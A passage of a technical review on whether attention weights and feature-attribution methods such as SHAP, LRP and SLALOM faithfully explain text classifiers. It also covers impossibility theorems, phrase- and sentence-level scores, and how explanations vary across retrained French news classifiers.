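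The dispute was about networks simpler than transformers. Most of the experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, which produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each state a weight, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the states. Each text therefore has one list of weights, whereas a transformer computes new ones in every layer.

### Swapping the weights

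In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on seven two-class datasets, including film reviews, news stories and hospital records, and on question answering and inference tasks.

Jain and Wallace found that an LSTM's attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On IMDB reviews, Kendall's τ was 0.37 between the weights and the gradients, and about 0.30 between the weights and the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both were around 0.1. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words can lower τ, but this can't fully explain the low values. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ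 with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on the IMDB reviews.

They then changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving the hidden states alone. First they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. Next they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the predicted probability stayed at 0.01. The new weights were often almost as different from the originals as is mathematically possible. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words seem to decide the label and changing the weights did change the prediction.

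An LSTM makes this possible because the hidden state at "was" also carries information about the words around it. A heat map colours the word "was", but the attention layer weighted a vector that may describe half the sentence. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing is the cause, and the better results with the word-by-word encoder support that suspicion.

### Training a model to have misleading weights

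Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained network computes its weights from the same states that it averages, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any trained model. Searching separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, since an average IMDB review has 179 of them and the output is a single number. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

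They proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of LSTM, using only tasks with two classes. The first test gave every word equal weight, which lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news stories. If a model hardly needs its attention layer, we can learn little from shuffling its weights, so they dropped the two news datasets. For the second test, they trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary when only the seed changes. The weights were stable on SST, but on records without a diabetes diagnosis they varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable.

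The third test transferred the LSTM's weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights fall on informative words, they should help this network. The fourth trained a whole adversarial model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention weights to differ more. The table gives the simple network's F1 with weights from four sources, including adversarial models trained with λ = 0.001.

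| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights were better than those the simple network learned on its own, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But this test measures whether the highlighted words are informative about the label in general, not whether the LSTM relied on them for a particular prediction, as faithfulness requires.

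The adversarial model for IMDB is a serious problem for anyone who reads attention weights as faithful explanations, because it is a properly trained, accurate classifier whose attention highlights unhelpful words. Its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary LSTM, and its weights differed from the ordinary ones by 0.615, out of a maximum possible difference of 0.693. Those weights helped the simple network less than equal weights did. On the diabetes records, where attention matters more, the same setting lowered the adversarial model's F1 to 0.690.

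Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for misleading attention weights, which makes them less likely, but a user who sees only a heat map can't check for them. Jain and Wallace therefore have the stronger argument on faithfulness, at least for these LSTMs. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to researchers who want one true account of a prediction, though they allow that attention can provide plausible explanations.

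Later work left the question open for other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the adversarial training on question answering and inference, but the training failed to produce different weights. A survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), describes a third 2019 study in which Serrano and Smith had to remove a considerable number of words before the decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* (2021), multiplying each weight by its gradient predicts word importance better than the weight alone. This makes sense because a weight gives a state's share of the average, and the gradient measures how that share affects the output.

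Attention weights can also be uninformative in newer language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word, which models sometimes violate. When the model was likely to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes. "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages over many attention heads could hide a few that behave differently, but a heat map of the averages would not distinguish failures from successes.

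### Why repeating "good" need not raise the score

Attention also causes trouble for methods that ignore the weights. Many attribution methods implicitly describe the classifier as an additive model, in which each token has a weight and the output is the sum:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer cannot be such a model, apart from trivial cases. The proof uses texts that repeat a single token:

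1. In "good good good", all three tokens have the same query, key and value, so each receives an attention weight of 1/3.
2. The weighted average of three identical values is that same value. "Good" alone produces it too.
3. Everything after the attention step therefore receives the same input for one "good" as for three, and so does the next layer. The final output is the same as well.
4. An additive model gives b + w for one "good" and b + 3w for three. These are equal only if w is zero.

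The result holds for any number of layers and attention heads, and for models like BERT and GPT-2. It also covers additive models in which a token's weight depends on its position. The trivial exceptions are outputs that are constant or depend only on the first token.

The proof's main assumption is that the transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in real transformers. With them, the three copies of "good" are no longer identical, so the first step fails. The proof also assumes that the text contains only copies of one token, but BERT normally adds a special token at the start. If all tokens receive equal attention, the special token's share is 1/2 with one copy of "good", 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three, so the network's output can depend on the text's length.

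Leemann and colleagues reply that a real network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far too many texts for a network of reasonable size. This isn't convincing, because a sum is an average multiplied by the number of tokens, and a network that can detect the length could approximate that one multiplication and use it for every text. The theorem suggests that sums are unnatural for transformers, but it doesn't prove that BERT can't compute one.

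Their experiments with unmodified models used texts generated from ten words. They gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5 and drew the labels from a model that adds the weights. Small networks without attention learned the sum reasonably well. Transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" was repeated, and extra layers didn't help. A long run of "perfect" would almost never occur in such training data, so part of the failure could come from unfamiliar inputs. But additive models also described the transformers' outputs poorly on texts from the artificial dataset.

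The true weight of "perfect" was 1.5. SHAP's scores for BERT and GPT-2 were above this in short texts and below it in long ones, as Shapley values should be if the model's output is nearly constant. Suppose a model gives 6 to a text with any number of copies of "perfect" and 0 to an empty text. Each copy then scores 6 when there is one, 1.5 when there are four and 0.6 when there are ten. These scores describe the model correctly, but a scientist who uses a classifier to learn about its subject might mistake them for the weights that generated the data.

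### SLALOM's two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a weighted average, in a model they call SLALOM. Each token gets a value v, which is the output it would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines its share when other tokens are present:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

In an invented example, "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0, and "great" has a value of 3 and an importance of 1.39. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, "great" counts four times as much as "the". "The great" scores (0.5 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.5, while both "great" and "great great" score 3. A single number per word would not show that "the" has a positive value but lowers the score here, because it takes a share of the average away from a more positive word.

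If a model has this form, you can calculate its scores from a few runs. Running each token alone gives its value, and running it with a reference token gives its relative importance. For example, if two tokens have values of 0.5 and 3 and the pair gives 2.5, the second token has four-fifths of the weight, because 2.5 lies four-fifths of the way from 0.5 to 3. A text with twenty different tokens needs 39 runs. This shortcut is numerically unstable in practice, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to many runs instead. The faster version, SLALOM-eff, uses random pairs of tokens, while the more accurate one, SLALOM-fidel, removes random tokens from the text being explained. The random pairs are very unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on, so SLALOM-eff is vulnerable to the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

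One test removed up to ten tokens from film and restaurant reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, LRP. This is strong evidence that a weighted average describes these classifiers better than a sum does, even though LRP wasn't designed for such predictions.

SLALOM's advantage disappeared when the test measured only how well each method ranked the words. SLALOM-fidel and SHAP both averaged 0.032 on IMDB (lower is better), and LIME was nearly as good on BERT. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for finding influential words but still poor at predicting what happens when several of them are removed. SLALOM is also fairly fast. With 5,000 samples, explaining a text took 2.0 seconds for SLALOM-eff, 3.8 for SLALOM-fidel, 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP. Integrated gradients and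 LRP took 0.02 seconds.

To rank tokens, Leemann and colleagues combined the two scores into one, v · exp(s), which they present as proportional to the effect of slightly removing a token. Their derivation instead gives α(v − F), where F is the score of the full text. For "the" in "the great", this is −0.4, which correctly shows that the word lowers the score, but the combined score is +0.5. The two formulas agree only when F is zero, so even a method that gives each token two scores can get the sign of an effect wrong when it combines them.

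They also claim that values and importances serve different purposes. Values correlated much more strongly than importances with the word weights of a simple word-counting classifier (0.64 against 0.34). But importances were barely better than values at picking out the words that people had marked (0.724 against 0.716, where 0.5 is chance).

SLALOM's more basic limitation is that it can't represent one word reversing the effect of another, though it does capture how words compete for attention. It takes a weighted average of word scores, which always lies between the lowest and highest score, so it can't reproduce the −1.5 of "not good" from words that score −0.5 and +2 on their own. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

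### What Bilodeau and colleagues prove impossible

A second theorem, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024), concerns what users can infer from the scores. It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, which have both properties, but not plain gradients or LIME.

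The task is to infer how the output would change if one feature changed a little. A refused loan applicant might want to know whether a higher or lower value would help, and a developer might want to know whether the model reacts to a feature at all. Consider two models that each take a single input and output 0 at the baseline input of 0. The first model's output rises by 0.5 per unit, so it is 5 when the input is 10. The second model's output rises by 1 per unit until the input reaches 7.5, then falls by 1 per unit, so it is also 5 when the input is 10. Completeness requires a score of 5 in both cases, but raising the input from 10 to 11 raises the first output to 5.5 and lowers the second to 4.

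Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the models are flexible enough. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both, because the model can bend somewhere between the input and the baseline. Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to judge whether a model's output is rising or falling. If the user has at least an 80% chance of being right about every rising model, they have at most a 20% chance of being right about some falling models. They would do as well by ignoring the scores and guessing "rising" 80% of the time.

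SHAP and integrated gradients have the two properties, and the theorem shows that having them isn't enough for this task. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as a different claim, that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

A guarantee over all flexible models is a demanding standard, since trained models might not be as difficult as the worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a simple family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all these experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

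None of the experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to text because it assumes that inputs vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The entries of its embedding do vary continuously, but few users want to know what happens when one of them rises slightly. Still, a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that deleting the word would lower the score. In "not good", for example, "good" has a positive Shapley value even though removing it raises the score.

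The theorem does not rule out every approach. All common methods work if the model is linear, and the gradient reliably detects whether a model reacts to sufficiently small changes. A user can also test the model directly by changing the input and running the model again. In the paper's example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a reaction over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. Text can require far fewer runs, since occlusion needs only one extra run per word.

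### Scores for pairs and phrases

If one number per word is too little, an explanation can include more numbers. An interaction score gives a pair of words its own number:

interaction of a and b = f(a and b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

For "not good" this is the −3 that other methods have to divide between the words. Extended versions of Shapley values do the same for larger combinations. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an IMDB review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, which is more than anyone would read even if a computer could calculate them all.

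Treating a phrase as one unit keeps the list short. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach with proofs that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed.

A person or an algorithm then has to choose the groups, and *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options. Early methods calculated scores for phrases by decomposing the network, which requires access to its internals. A 2020 method by Chen, Zheng and Ji repeatedly splits the text into smaller groups and scores each one, and a 2023 method allows groups of words that aren't next to each other. Both struggle with long texts. MExGen, from 2024, starts with large units such as paragraphs and subdivides only the highest-scoring one. This saves time but can miss a decisive phrase in a paragraph that scored lower overall.

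Interactions also occur between groups of words, so scoring groups does not remove the problem. In "Everyone told me this film was wonderful. They were wrong.", the second sentence reverses the first, and a method that scores sentences has to divide that effect between them.

### Scoring whole sentences

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested sentence scores in *More Than Words*, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles that were either promotional or neutral. For SHAP, they deleted whole sentences instead of tokens, which makes the calculation easier because eight sentences have only 256 subsets.

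Sentence scores were more stable than token scores when SHAP was run repeatedly on the same text and model. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the overlap between the top quarters of two rankings was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens. The gain depended on deleting whole sentences. Adding up token scores afterwards to get sentence scores often gave less stable results than the token scores themselves.

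Between two models that differed only in their random seed, sentence explanations overlapped more than token explanations on the film reviews and medical abstracts, by 5 to 22 points, but less on the Wikipedia articles, by 4 to 25 points. Zafar and colleagues also compared trained models with partly randomised ones, where a good method should produce different explanations. Sentence explanations overlapped less than token explanations in ten of twelve cases, which they count as a success.

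Some of that success comes from comparing so few units, which makes both complete disagreement and complete agreement much more likely. The top quarter of eight sentences is two sentences, and two random pairs share no sentence 54% of the time. For BERT on film reviews, the trained and randomised models had no top sentences in common in 49% of cases. With 200 tokens, two random sets of 50 almost always share some.

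Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label texts with about 10% of the words highlighted. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On the Wikipedia articles, it was 62%, 65% and 61%. They describe sentences as significantly better than tokens, but the difference in accuracy was not significant on either dataset at their own threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. The film review result also suggests that highlights can make people worse at a task they already do well.

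A sentence score loses detail. In "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful", the two halves may cancel out, which would give the sentence a score near zero even though it contains the strongest words in the review.

### Letting the user choose the units

Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets users choose how to divide a text and then computes SHAP scores for the pieces. In their example, GPT-4o mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the new explanation attributed the decision to those phrases. The explanation's score on a deletion and insertion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

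Ten people used the tool to create explanations, and four machine learning experts compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The experts preferred the human-made units 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Participants without machine learning experience rated the tool's ease of use 3.0 out of 7, while those with experience rated it 5.0.

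CafGa requires considerable computation because it estimates the probability for each altered text from ten responses. With SHAP's usual settings, a text divided into 20 pieces would need up to 2,088 altered versions, or 20,880 responses. The interactive version uses fewer samples to keep the waiting time reasonable, which makes the scores less accurate.

The experts' preference is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible. People divide a text where they expect the evidence to be, and other people find the result helpful because they expect it there too. Boyle and colleagues include the deletion and insertion test to guard against this, but they admit that it is partly circular, because SHAP also works by deleting text. The test counts deleted words rather than deleted pieces, so isolating a short decisive phrase can improve the score simply because fewer irrelevant words are deleted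 with it. A user who keeps adjusting the pieces until the score rises may also end up with pieces that reflect the user's theory of the prediction as much as the model's behaviour.

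## One hundred retrained copies of a French news classifier

Training the same classifier twice rarely produces the same network, because the training program makes random choices that depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the network's weights. Two versions may be equally accurate and still produce different heat maps for the same text. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained a French news classifier 100 times to find out how different the maps are, and compared its explanations with the highlights of 42 people who did the same task.

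### Equally accurate models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Largely the same team had already studied its consequences for heat maps. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, call models equivalent if their accuracies do not differ significantly. For accuracies a and b on n test texts, they compute

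z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n), with p = (a + b)/2

and treat the models as equivalent if z is no more than 1.96. With 1,000 test articles and accuracies around 96%, this allows a gap of about 1.2 percentage points, or 12 articles. A larger test set would allow a smaller gap, so equivalence depends partly on how many articles the researchers happen to have.

The researchers fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT with 110 million parameters, to distinguish opinion pieces from news reports. They did this 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, using a different random seed each time. The seed determined the starting weights of the final classification layers, the order of the articles, and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, too widely to treat all the models as equivalent, but the 100 most accurate models all scored between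 95.4% and 96.6%.

They explained the classification of two short news texts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network to the words. Among the 100 most accurate models, explanations from different seeds correlated at only 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. For a report on an opposition motion, LRP gave high scores to punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions in the models from seeds 1 and 2, but to "parties", "government" and "European Union" in the model from seed 3. All three models correctly classified the report as news, but a developer who saw only one explanation could conclude either that the classifier relies on punctuation and conjunctions or that it relies on political terms, depending on the seed.

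### The excerpts and their readers

People also give different reasons for the same answer, so in their 2026 study Bogaert and colleagues asked whether the models vary more than people do. They again fine-tuned CamemBERT on 8,000 Belgian press articles, half news and half opinion, using seeds 0 to 99. They seem to have kept all 100 models rather than selecting a subset of equivalent ones, so accuracy may have varied more than among the models selected earlier.

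Twenty-six journalism students classified 60 excerpts, each the opening lines of an article. They also highlighted the words behind their choice in yellow (slightly important), orange (important) or red (very important). All the students agreed on the class of only 16 excerpts. The researchers chose five news and five opinion excerpts from these and recruited 16 more people to annotate them, so each excerpt had 41 or 42 readers.

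All 100 models agreed on how to classify eight of the ten excerpts. The other two were opinion pieces, and 96 models classified one of them correctly. All 42 readers recognised the other, which the study calls Opin 2, as opinion, but 43 models predicted opinion and 57 predicted news.

Because of how the excerpts were selected, the readers look more united than they would be on ordinary articles. Their largest split was 34 to 6, on a news excerpt. The students had been unanimous, so all six dissenters must have been among the 16 later recruits. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that people may find opinion easier to recognise, because readers were unanimous on four of the five opinion excerpts and only one of the five news excerpts. The students' first round is evidence against this, since they were unanimous on ten news excerpts and six opinion excerpts.

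The models had a different disadvantage, because they had learned from articles of up to 512 tokens, while the excerpts had 69 to 129. In the earlier study's collection, opinion pieces averaged 705 tokens and news reports 360, so a model could have learned that short texts are usually news. That would explain why every error was an opinion excerpt mistaken for news. A heat map could not reveal such a rule, because it scores individual words, not the length of the text.

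### Comparing each explanation with the average

The similarity measure comes from Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. For a given text, take one model's list of word scores, average the lists of all the other models, and compute Pearson's correlation between the two. Repeat this for every model and average the results:

similarity = (1/m) Σₛ corr(aₛ, mean of aₜ over all t ≠ s)

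Here aₛ is the list of scores from model s, and m is the number of models. The measure is 1 for identical explanations and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adding the same number to all of one model's scores does not change it. Bogaert and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to know whether models agree on which words matter more than others.

Comparing each explanation with the mean gives higher numbers than comparing explanations in pairs, because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual models. If every pair of explanations correlates at r, each one correlates with the mean of many others at about √r. A similarity of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about 0.49 between pairs, and 0.45 to about 0.20. The earlier study's correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 were close to pairwise ones and would be roughly 0.39 and 0.65 if measured against the mean.

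A middling score can also occur when the models split into groups with different explanations. Suppose half the explanations put all their weight on one word and the other half put it all on another. The average explanation then marks both words, and each individual explanation correlates with it at about 0.7, even though the two groups highlight different words. The researchers plotted the explanations to look for such groups and saw no clear ones.

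They also computed a top-k version, which keeps the k highest scores in each explanation and sets the rest to zero. At k = 1, each explanation keeps only one word, so the similarity depends on how many models share the same top word. Readers often marked several words with their strongest colour, leaving no single top word. The researchers therefore treated each of those words in turn as the top one, correlated each version with the average of the other readers' versions, and averaged the correlations for that reader.

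### What the models and readers agreed on

For the models, similarity rose with k and then levelled off, at 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion after about 20 words and at 0.6 to 0.8 for news after about 60. These values correspond to correlations between pairs of models of roughly 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion and 0.36 to 0.64 for news.

Readers, by contrast, agreed slightly more on opinion than on news. Opin 2, which divided the models almost evenly, was one of the two excerpts on which readers' highlights agreed most. Bogaert's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, which includes the same experiment, reports a similarity of 0.62 between readers on this excerpt.

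Readers agreed with one another more than the models did about which word was most important, but the models generally agreed more across all words.

However, high similarity across all words doesn't require shared evidence. In another of Bogaert's experiments, models learned to distinguish sentences containing "John" from sentences with a random word in its place. No word in the second group is evidence for its class, yet the explanations for that group had a similarity of about 0.7. The words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word tended to score highest. These sentences were ten words long, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to news excerpts, but it shows that different models can produce similar scores that don't identify any reason for the prediction.

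Opin 2 may show the same thing. The opening quotation mark and the first word, "Aujourd'hui" ("today"), had high scores both in the models that predicted news and in those that predicted opinion. The researchers suspect that these scores reflect the tokens' position rather than their meaning.

Readers and models also favoured different words, as these examples show in translation:

| Excerpt | Readers' highlights | High LRP scores |
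|---|---|---|
| News 2 | "figures", "study", "Monday", "January", numbers | quotation marks, "comments", "this Monday" |
| News 5 | quotation marks, reporting verbs | the same, plus "Friday", "that", "authorizes" |
| Opin 1 | "mock", "would do well", "worry", "retaliate" | "when", "however", "because", sentence boundaries |
| Opin 2 | "right" (in "to be right to"), repeated "And yes" | opinion models: "right", "be", "absurd"; news models: "authorizes", "confides" |

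Readers marked fewer, longer spans. They tended to colour whole phrases and leave the rest blank, while LRP scores rose and fell from one word to the next. Readers also used red most often, then orange, then yellow, whereas most LRP scores were low. Some of these differences come from the tools, because a reader can highlight a phrase in one movement but LRP scores every token separately. The study pooled the journalism students with the other readers, so it cannot show whether readers' backgrounds explain some of the variation in their highlights.

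### Rounding the scores to four colours

LRP scores can take any value from 0 to 1, while readers could only mark words red, orange or yellow, or leave them blank. To compare the two, Bogaert and colleagues rounded the LRP scores in two ways. The first divides the scale into four equal parts, so that scores above 0.75 become red, those from 0.50 to 0.75 orange, those from 0.25 to 0.50 yellow, and the rest blank. The second sets the limits separately for each excerpt, so that each colour covers as many words as it did in the readers' highlights.

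Both kinds of rounding raised the models' similarity on the top word and lowered it on all words, which brought both figures closer to the readers'. The limits based on readers' highlights had the stronger effect. With those limits, the models' similarity did not differ significantly from the readers' on five of the ten excerpts.

Ties explain much of the increase for the top word. Suppose one model gives "Monday" 0.95 and "study" 0.90, and another gives the reverse. Their top words differ, so their top-word similarity is about 0. After rounding, both words are red in both explanations, and the procedure for tied words gives a similarity of about 0.7, even though the models and their evidence haven't changed. Bogaert and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ties can inflate correlations in this way, and they advise interpreting the increase with caution.

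They nevertheless describe rounding as increasing the similarity between model and human explanations, which is easy to misread because the measure compares models only with other models and readers only with other readers. After rounding, the models' explanations differ from one another about as much as the readers' do, but the models could still be highlighting entirely different words from the readers. The models' averaged heat maps looked almost the same before and after rounding, and resembled the readers' maps more only when the researchers showed just the words in the strongest colour.

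Rounding happens after the prediction, so it doesn't change the network's weights or the predicted class. It can make a map easier to read and perhaps more plausible, although nobody asked readers whether the rounded maps convinced them more. According to the study, such adjustments could improve plausibility without compromising faithfulness, but according to Bogaert's thesis, they reduce faithfulness. The thesis is right, at least if the original scores were faithful. Rounding hides the difference between scores of 0.51 and 0.74, and when the limits are based on readers' highlights, the number of red words depends on the readers rather than on the classifier.

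### Different evidence or an unreliable method

One possible explanation for the variation across seeds is that the models use different evidence. News reports contain many clues, including quotation marks, reporting verbs and dates, and a model can reach 96% accuracy without using all of them. If the models use different clues, faithful attributions should differ too. This may be true even if the models agree on the class of an excerpt, because two models can give a text the same label and still react differently when someone deletes a word.

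The other possibility is that LRP adds errors of its own. LRP always gives the same scores for the same model and text, but small differences between two networks' weights could change the scores far more than they change the networks' behaviour.

Bogaert and colleagues assume that LRP is "sufficiently faithful", while acknowledging that it isn't perfect. The assumption matters because their measurements would look the same whether or not unfaithful explanations caused the variation, a question the earlier study had explicitly left open.

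The best evidence in LRP's favour comes from a test in Bogaert's thesis. It used 10,000 ten-word sentences in which the only clue to the class was whether a name was "John" or "James". The models classified every test sentence correctly, and the explanations from 100 seeds were almost identical, with high scores only on the name. Changing the seed therefore does not always make LRP's explanations vary widely. But, as with other planted clues, this result may not hold for ordinary articles. Even in this simple test, adding a full stop to every sentence moved some of the score to the last word and made the explanations slightly less stable. Either the models used the full stop or LRP scored it too highly.

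For Opin 2, 57 models predicted "news" and 43 predicted "opinion", and the highest-scoring words of the two camps hardly overlapped. This may not mean that the models used different evidence, because the researchers explained the class that each model predicted. A model that is 51% sure of news and one that is 51% sure of opinion may weigh the words almost identically, but their maps will still differ if one shows the evidence for news and the other the evidence for opinion. Explaining the same class for all 100 models would remove this problem.

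Training only part of the model makes the explanations more stable. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert froze CamemBERT's main layers and trained only the classification layers on top. Average accuracy stayed at 96%, but the explanations varied much less. For one 51-word text, the top seven words from each of 100 partly frozen models came from a pool of only ten, while those from the fully trained models included most of the text. Storing the weights with less precision did not reduce the variation.

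This doesn't reveal the cause either. Frozen models share nearly all their weights, so they are less able to use different evidence, and any errors LRP makes in the shared layers will be similar for all of them. Bogaert and Standaert say that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it, because the frozen layers come from one random training run.

A deletion test across models could distinguish between the two possible reasons the explanations differ. For one excerpt, the test would delete the five top words in each model's explanation, then run all 100 models on each of the 100 shortened texts. If the models use different evidence, a model's confidence should fall more when its own top words are missing than when another model's are. If confidence falls equally in both cases, we can learn little about the models from the variation in their explanations. Texts with missing words are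 unfamiliar inputs, but this affects both sides of the comparison, and 10,000 runs per excerpt are feasible for a model of this size.

One could also plant two clues that always appear together in training, either of which is enough to determine the class. Depending on the seed, a model might rely mainly on one clue or the other. Testing the model on texts that contain only one of the clues would show which it relies on, and LRP should then give that clue the higher score when both are present.

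### The same problem in tables of data

Explanations also vary between accurate models with methods other than LRP and data other than text. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 tabular datasets for yes-or-no predictions, with fixed columns such as age or number of previous convictions. The study trained four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and compared their SHAP scores only for cases in which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5.

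The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. Trees can represent interactions between inputs and logistic regression can't, so the two have to assign credit differently even when they reach the same answer. Some of the gap might come from the software, because the study used different versions of SHAP for trees and logistic regression. But XGBoost and LightGBM, two similar tree-based programs, correlated at only 0.73 even though the software computes Shapley values exactly for both, so most of the difference between those two must come from the models themselves.

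The study also concludes that random variation in training does not explain the gap, because XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical explanations. This is weak evidence, since XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings and a new seed probably produced the same model. Small neural networks are a better comparison for CamemBERT, and explanations from pairs of them correlated at only 0.55 on average. Thackshanaramana suspects that differences in starting weights and training order cause this low correlation, and leaves open whether the findings extend to transformers.

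One proposed remedy is to train several models and rely on an explanation only if they agree on it. In Thackshanaramana's data, a fifth model agreed with the explanation of four others 89% of the time when the average correlation among the four was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. This check is useful to a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes news from opinion in general, because a reason that disappears with a new seed is weak evidence about journalism. Agreement doesn't show whether the explanation is true of any particular model, since all the models could share the same error.

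Someone affected by a decision needs to know about the particular model that made it. Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated court judgment for which the explanations of equivalent models differ greatly, and argue that presenting only one explanation would be partly arbitrary. If the models use different evidence, the arbitrary step is the choice of one model over the others, not the explanation of the model chosen, and the defendant could reasonably object to that choice. If LRP causes the variation, the explanation may be false even for the model that decided the case, and training another 99 models would not correct it.

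## Hate speech classifiers trained on the labels of two groups

The 100 French news classifiers all learned from the same labels, so their explanations could differ only because of the random seed. Hate speech labels can also differ, because people disagree about which messages are hateful, and a classifier learns the judgements of whoever labelled its training data. In *Change My Mind*, Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto (2022) trained one hate speech classifier on the labels of three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and another on the labels of three doctoral students with Western backgrounds. They compared the two classifiers' explanations of the same tweets and concluded that the words that make a sentence offensive depend on the annotators' cultural background. The comparison hardly supports this conclusion, plausible as it is, because the classifiers had learned so little.

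### Six annotators and 1,120 tweets

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, had built the dataset from tweets posted around the Brexit referendum of June 2016. They searched for words such as "immigrant", "Muslim" and "deport", and picked 1,120 tweets at random from the results. Six volunteers labelled every tweet. Three were immigrants, whom the researchers called the target group, and the other three formed the control group. The control group had experience in linguistic annotation, so the groups differed in more than background.

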